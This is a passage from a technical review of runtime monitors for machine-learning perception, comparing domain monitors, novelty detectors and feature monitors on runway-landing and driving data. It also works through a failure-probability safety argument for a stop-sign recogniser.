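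The domain monitor's availability cost of 15.9% consists of images from outside the cone on which the model happened to be right. Counting these against the monitor is unfair, because a domain monitor is supposed to reject them. A similar objection applies to the novelty detector's score if the detector's purpose is to find unusual images. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

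### How far the two monitors overlap

The domain monitor rejects 20.5% of the images, the novelty detector 19.1%, and at least one of them 34.9%. The share that both reject is therefore

20.5% + 19.1% − 34.9% = 4.7%

Dario and colleagues do not publish this figure. Because their table is rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 4.4% to 5.0%. If the two monitors were statistically independent, both would reject 20.5% of 19.1%, or 3.9%. The same subtraction works for the safety gains, which shows how often the model failed in each group. For every 1,000 images:

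| Alarm from | Images | Model failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| Domain monitor only | 158 | 33 | 21% |
| Novelty detector only | 144 | 28 | 19% |
| Neither | 651 | 127 | 20% |

The novelty detector flags 47 of the 205 images from outside the cone (23%) and 144 of the 795 from inside it (18%). Used as a monitor for the cone, it would have a miss rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. These rates add up to 95%, compared with 100% for a monitor that guesses without using its input.

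Neither alarm predicts the model's failures well. The model fails on 22% of the images from outside the cone and 20% of those from inside. It fails on 21% of the images that the novelty detector rejects and 20% of those it accepts. It fails on 38% of the images that the feature monitor rejects. The 28% failure rate in the first row of the table may suggest that two alarms together predict failure better than one, but it is based on about 29 failures in the whole test set.

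Some of these differences may be due to chance. The gap between 22% and 20% would be within ordinary sampling error even if all 2,212 images were independent. But the images show only 79 runways, and images of the same runway resemble each other, which increases the uncertainty. The gap between 23% and 18% is therefore also less certain than it would be if the images were independent.

The experiment also uses only one dataset and one model, and Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's scores hold only for the model and domain tested. The novelty detector is deliberately simple. Its four statistics describe the whole picture and barely change when a distant runway is 3.1 nautical miles away instead of 2.9. A detector that measured the runway's size and tilt might flag many more departures from the cone. The domain monitor checks only the geometric part of the written domain.

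The novelty detector raises an alarm on 18% of the test images inside the cone, which show runways other than those in the training set. If the team used the 1% tails that they mention, and the fitted distributions were accurate, the detector would reject at most about 8% of the training images. New scenery is a plausible cause of the difference, as it was for the German road images in an earlier section.

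### Monitors compared with chance on the road

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same three measures to compare monitors, including a random one. They ran a larger detector from the YOLOv5 family on American street images, which they first grouped by weather, type of road, time of day and picture quality. The detector was unreliable in two of the ten groups, so they defined a domain that excludes the conditions typical of those two. About 87% of the validation images were inside this domain, and they assumed that another monitor would enforce it.

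They then tested monitors that use the same conditions to predict whether the detector will miss an object in each image. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images with a missed object |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44% | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 47% |
| Decision tree | 40% | 48% |
| Neural network | 8% | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules (their own) | 3% | 55% |

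Naive Bayes is a simple statistical classifier, and the fuzzy rules give an image a degree of membership in each group of conditions. The first two learned monitors perform about as well as the random one, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge. The fuzzy rules raise better alarms but catch very few errors, with a safety gain of 1.75%. The fuzzy rules caught no errors in a second test, which counted only missed objects that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

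Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the domain, which they had limited to conditions where the detector is reliable. But the detector still missed something in at least 40% of the images inside that domain, so the monitors still had many errors to catch. Small differences between the monitors' scores mean little, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, and the published totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

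### Fog and other corruptions

Dario and colleagues also applied five artificial corruptions to the test images, each at three levels of severity. Fog is the most revealing because it falls outside the written domain, but the domain monitor cannot detect it. The monitor therefore produces the same result for each foggy image as for the clear original, and accepts nearly 80% of the foggy images.

| Fog | Model fails on | Novelty detector rejects | Model right on those rejected | Feature monitor rejects |
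|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 40% | 78% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 79% | 75% | 14% |
| Heavy | 29% | 95% | 70% | 17% |

In heavy fog, the novelty detector catches most of the departures from the operational design domain that the domain monitor should have caught. The detector looks wasteful when judged by the model's errors, because the model was right on about 70% of the images it rejected. But all of those images were outside the written domain, so none of the alarms was false by that standard. The detector misses only 5% of the departures in heavy fog, but 60% in light fog.

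An alarm from this detector would still be poor evidence of fog. Suppose one image in a hundred shows heavy fog and the rest are like the ordinary test images. Since the detector also rejects 19% of ordinary images, only about 5% of its alarms would come from foggy ones. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare, but the aircraft would have to handle alarms on ordinary images during every approach. An instrument that measures visibility would enforce the fog condition better, where the operator can install one. The novelty detector is more useful for conditions without such an instrument.

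Its performance also varies with the type of corruption. It rejected every image with medium defocus blur and nearly every image with even light noise. But it rejected only 19% of images with medium frosted blur, about the same share as of clean images, even though this blur raised the model's failure rate from 20% to 39%. The four statistics evidently stayed within their usual ranges on the frosted images.

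### Monitors of the model scope

The feature monitor was the best of the three at finding errors on ordinary images, but it did badly on noisy ones. At the highest noise level, the model failed on 82% of the images. The feature monitor rejected 13% of the images, and the model was wrong on only 36% of those. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught more than twice as many errors.

Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor built on the model's features suffers from the same disturbances as the model. Another possible reason is that the monitor examines the features of boxes that the model has drawn. When the model draws no box, there may be nothing to examine. On the ordinary test set the model found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. That means about 484 missed runways but only about 260 wrong boxes, so the model must have drawn no box at all on at least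 220 images, roughly half of its failures. (The count is approximate because the published figures do not quite agree. With one runway per image, 21.9% missed runways should give a failure rate of at least 21.9%, not 20.2%.)

Valentin and colleagues monitor features in a way that explains each alarm. Their model estimates where the runway's four corners are. It divides the image into a grid of 256 patches and represents each patch as a list of 384 numbers. An algorithm then finds 512 recurring patterns in these lists, called atoms. Combining about eight atoms nearly reproduces the list for any patch. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the colours or textures of a particular image source.

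Valentin and colleagues sorted the atoms into two kinds by comparing how often each is active in images from two simulators and two satellite services. They labelled the half whose rates varied least across these sources "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". Contentful atoms carry about 82% of the weight in the model's final step. The monitor treats the output as untrustworthy by default, and its trust rises with each of 34 selected atoms that is active. If the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can look up which expected atoms were missing, whereas Dario and colleagues' boxes can show only that some values were unusual.

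The AUROC of 0.96 mentioned earlier shows only that this monitor can recognise whether an image contains a runway. Valentin and colleagues did not test whether it detects the model's errors when a runway is present, so its safety gain and availability cost cannot be compared with the box monitor's. This matters for landing because, as they note, an error of more than two pixels in a corner can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres. Every expected atom could be active while the model misplaces a corner by three pixels.

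The share of weight on contentful atoms doesn't establish that the model is accurate either. A second version of the model, trained from scratch, had almost the same share, 80%, but its average error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The labels also depend on the four image sources. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky would count as contentful. The monitor might then treat good weather as evidence that the model has recognized the runway.

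A domain monitor could catch errors that this monitor misses. If an aircraft approached the wrong runway, edges and threshold markings would still be in view and all the right atoms could be active, but the aircraft's position would show that it was the wrong runway.

### The failure probability of a stop-sign recogniser

None of these experiments shows how a monitor contributes to a safety target. Kläs and colleagues work through such a calculation for their stop-sign recogniser, which the developers intend for public streets in Germany. The target is that the component misses a stop sign without warning with a probability of at most 0.002. Let

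- t be the probability that it misses a sign inside the domain,
- o be the probability that the vehicle uses it outside the domain,
- b be the share of outside uses that a monitor detects.

Nobody can test a representative sample of outside uses, so Kläs and colleagues count every undetected one as a failure. The total failure probability is then at most

t(1 − o) + o(1 − b)

If the vehicle never leaves the domain, t can be as high as 0.002. Kläs and colleagues want 99.99% confidence, so the miss rate measured in testing has to be lower than 0.002. The recogniser must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images of stop signs.

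Suppose that o is 0.0005 and there is no monitor. Use outside the domain then takes up a quarter of the 0.002 target, so t can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / 0.9995, or about 0.0015. In the same test, the recogniser could miss only about 105 signs.

For an added location check, Kläs and colleagues assume that the vehicle is abroad in half of all outside uses and that satellite positioning detects 99% of these. The check therefore detects 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of outside uses. The undetected remainder is 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025, so the limit on t rises to about 0.00175.

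A monitor that detects the recogniser's own errors has a larger effect here. If it detects a share a of the misses inside the domain, the bound becomes

t(1 − o)(1 − a) + o(1 − b)

In the example, the test contains about 200 misses and the monitor detects 85 of them. At the required level of confidence, that supports a value of only 0.30 for a. With both monitors, the limit on t is 0.0025:

(0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / (0.9995 × 0.70) ≈ 0.0025

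The published formula uses 1 − o − a instead of (1 − o)(1 − a). This omits the term o × a, which does not change the first four decimal places here.

| Measures in place | Highest permitted t |
|---|---|
| No outside use | 0.0020 |
| Outside use of 0.0005, no monitor | 0.0015 |
| Location check | 0.00175 |
| Error monitor | 0.0021 |
| Both | 0.0025 |

Mistakes in the test labels can lower the limit on t more than outside use does. If one label in a thousand is wrong and every wrong label hides a miss, the limit in every row has to fall by 0.001. In the first row, the recogniser would then have to miss fewer than 64 signs, instead of fewer than 149.

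### When outside use exceeds the target

The location check looks like a small refinement while outside use is rare. Suppose instead that o is 0.003. The outside uses alone then exceed the target of 0.002, and even a recogniser that never missed a German stop sign would fail. No test result can compensate for that. The monitors have to reduce the undetected part to at most 0.002:

0.003 × (1 − b) ≤ 0.002, so b ≥ 1/3

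A location check that detects 49.5% is enough. It leaves 0.0015 undetected, so t can be at most about 0.0005, which allows about two dozen misses in 100,000 images.

This works only if half of the outside uses still happen abroad. Kläs and colleagues expect outside use to increase over time, partly because the authorities may redesign the signs. If the increase in its probability from 0.0005 to 0.003 came entirely from new signs inside Germany, the probability of the vehicle being abroad would still be only 0.00025. The location check would then detect about 8% of outside uses, and the safety argument would fail. A novelty detector might recognise some of the new signs, but Kläs and colleagues would not assign it a number in the calculation.

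The assumption that every outside use fails is also severe, but it is the only one that holds whatever the departures turn out to be. French stop signs look much like German ones, so the recogniser would probably find many of them. The runway model failed on only 22% of the images from outside its cone. At that failure rate, an outside use of 0.003 would contribute less than 0.0007, and the target could be met without any monitor. But the 22% comes from the particular departures in LARD, and a developer would have no evidence that it applies to redesigned signs.

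### Why only the location check gets a number

Developers can test a satellite receiver at known positions on both sides of a border. Its error there does not depend on what the street looks like, so a few test sites can support a claim about many others. Records from vehicles already on the road show how often drivers go abroad. For a learned detector, however, developers have representative examples only from inside the domain.

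The runway results support this caution because no single detection rate describes them all. The same detector caught 40% of images with light fog, 95% with heavy fog and 19% with medium frosted blur.

The location check's 49.5% is less certain than it looks, though. Developers can measure the 99%, which is a property of the instrument. The 50% is an estimate of how outside uses divide between foreign streets and everything else, and nobody has a sample of "everything else", which is also the problem with the learned detector's rate. Kläs and colleagues accept expert judgment here if it is pessimistic enough. The example therefore combines a test result at 99.99% confidence with an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

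The developers could use the location check more safely by claiming a detection rate for each kind of departure separately. They could claim that it detects 99% of trips abroad, and list new signs as a separate risk with no monitor. They could treat a learned detector the same way. If they had a representative sample of snowy German streets, they could measure how often the detector rejects them and claim that rate for snow alone.

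Until then, the learned detector can run alongside the location check with a credit of zero. It cannot raise the calculated failure probability, because an extra alarm never turns a detected departure into an undetected one. The formula does not count false alarms, so a monitor that rejected every image would meet any target. The developers therefore also have to limit the loss of availability, which was 15% of all images for the runway's novelty detector.
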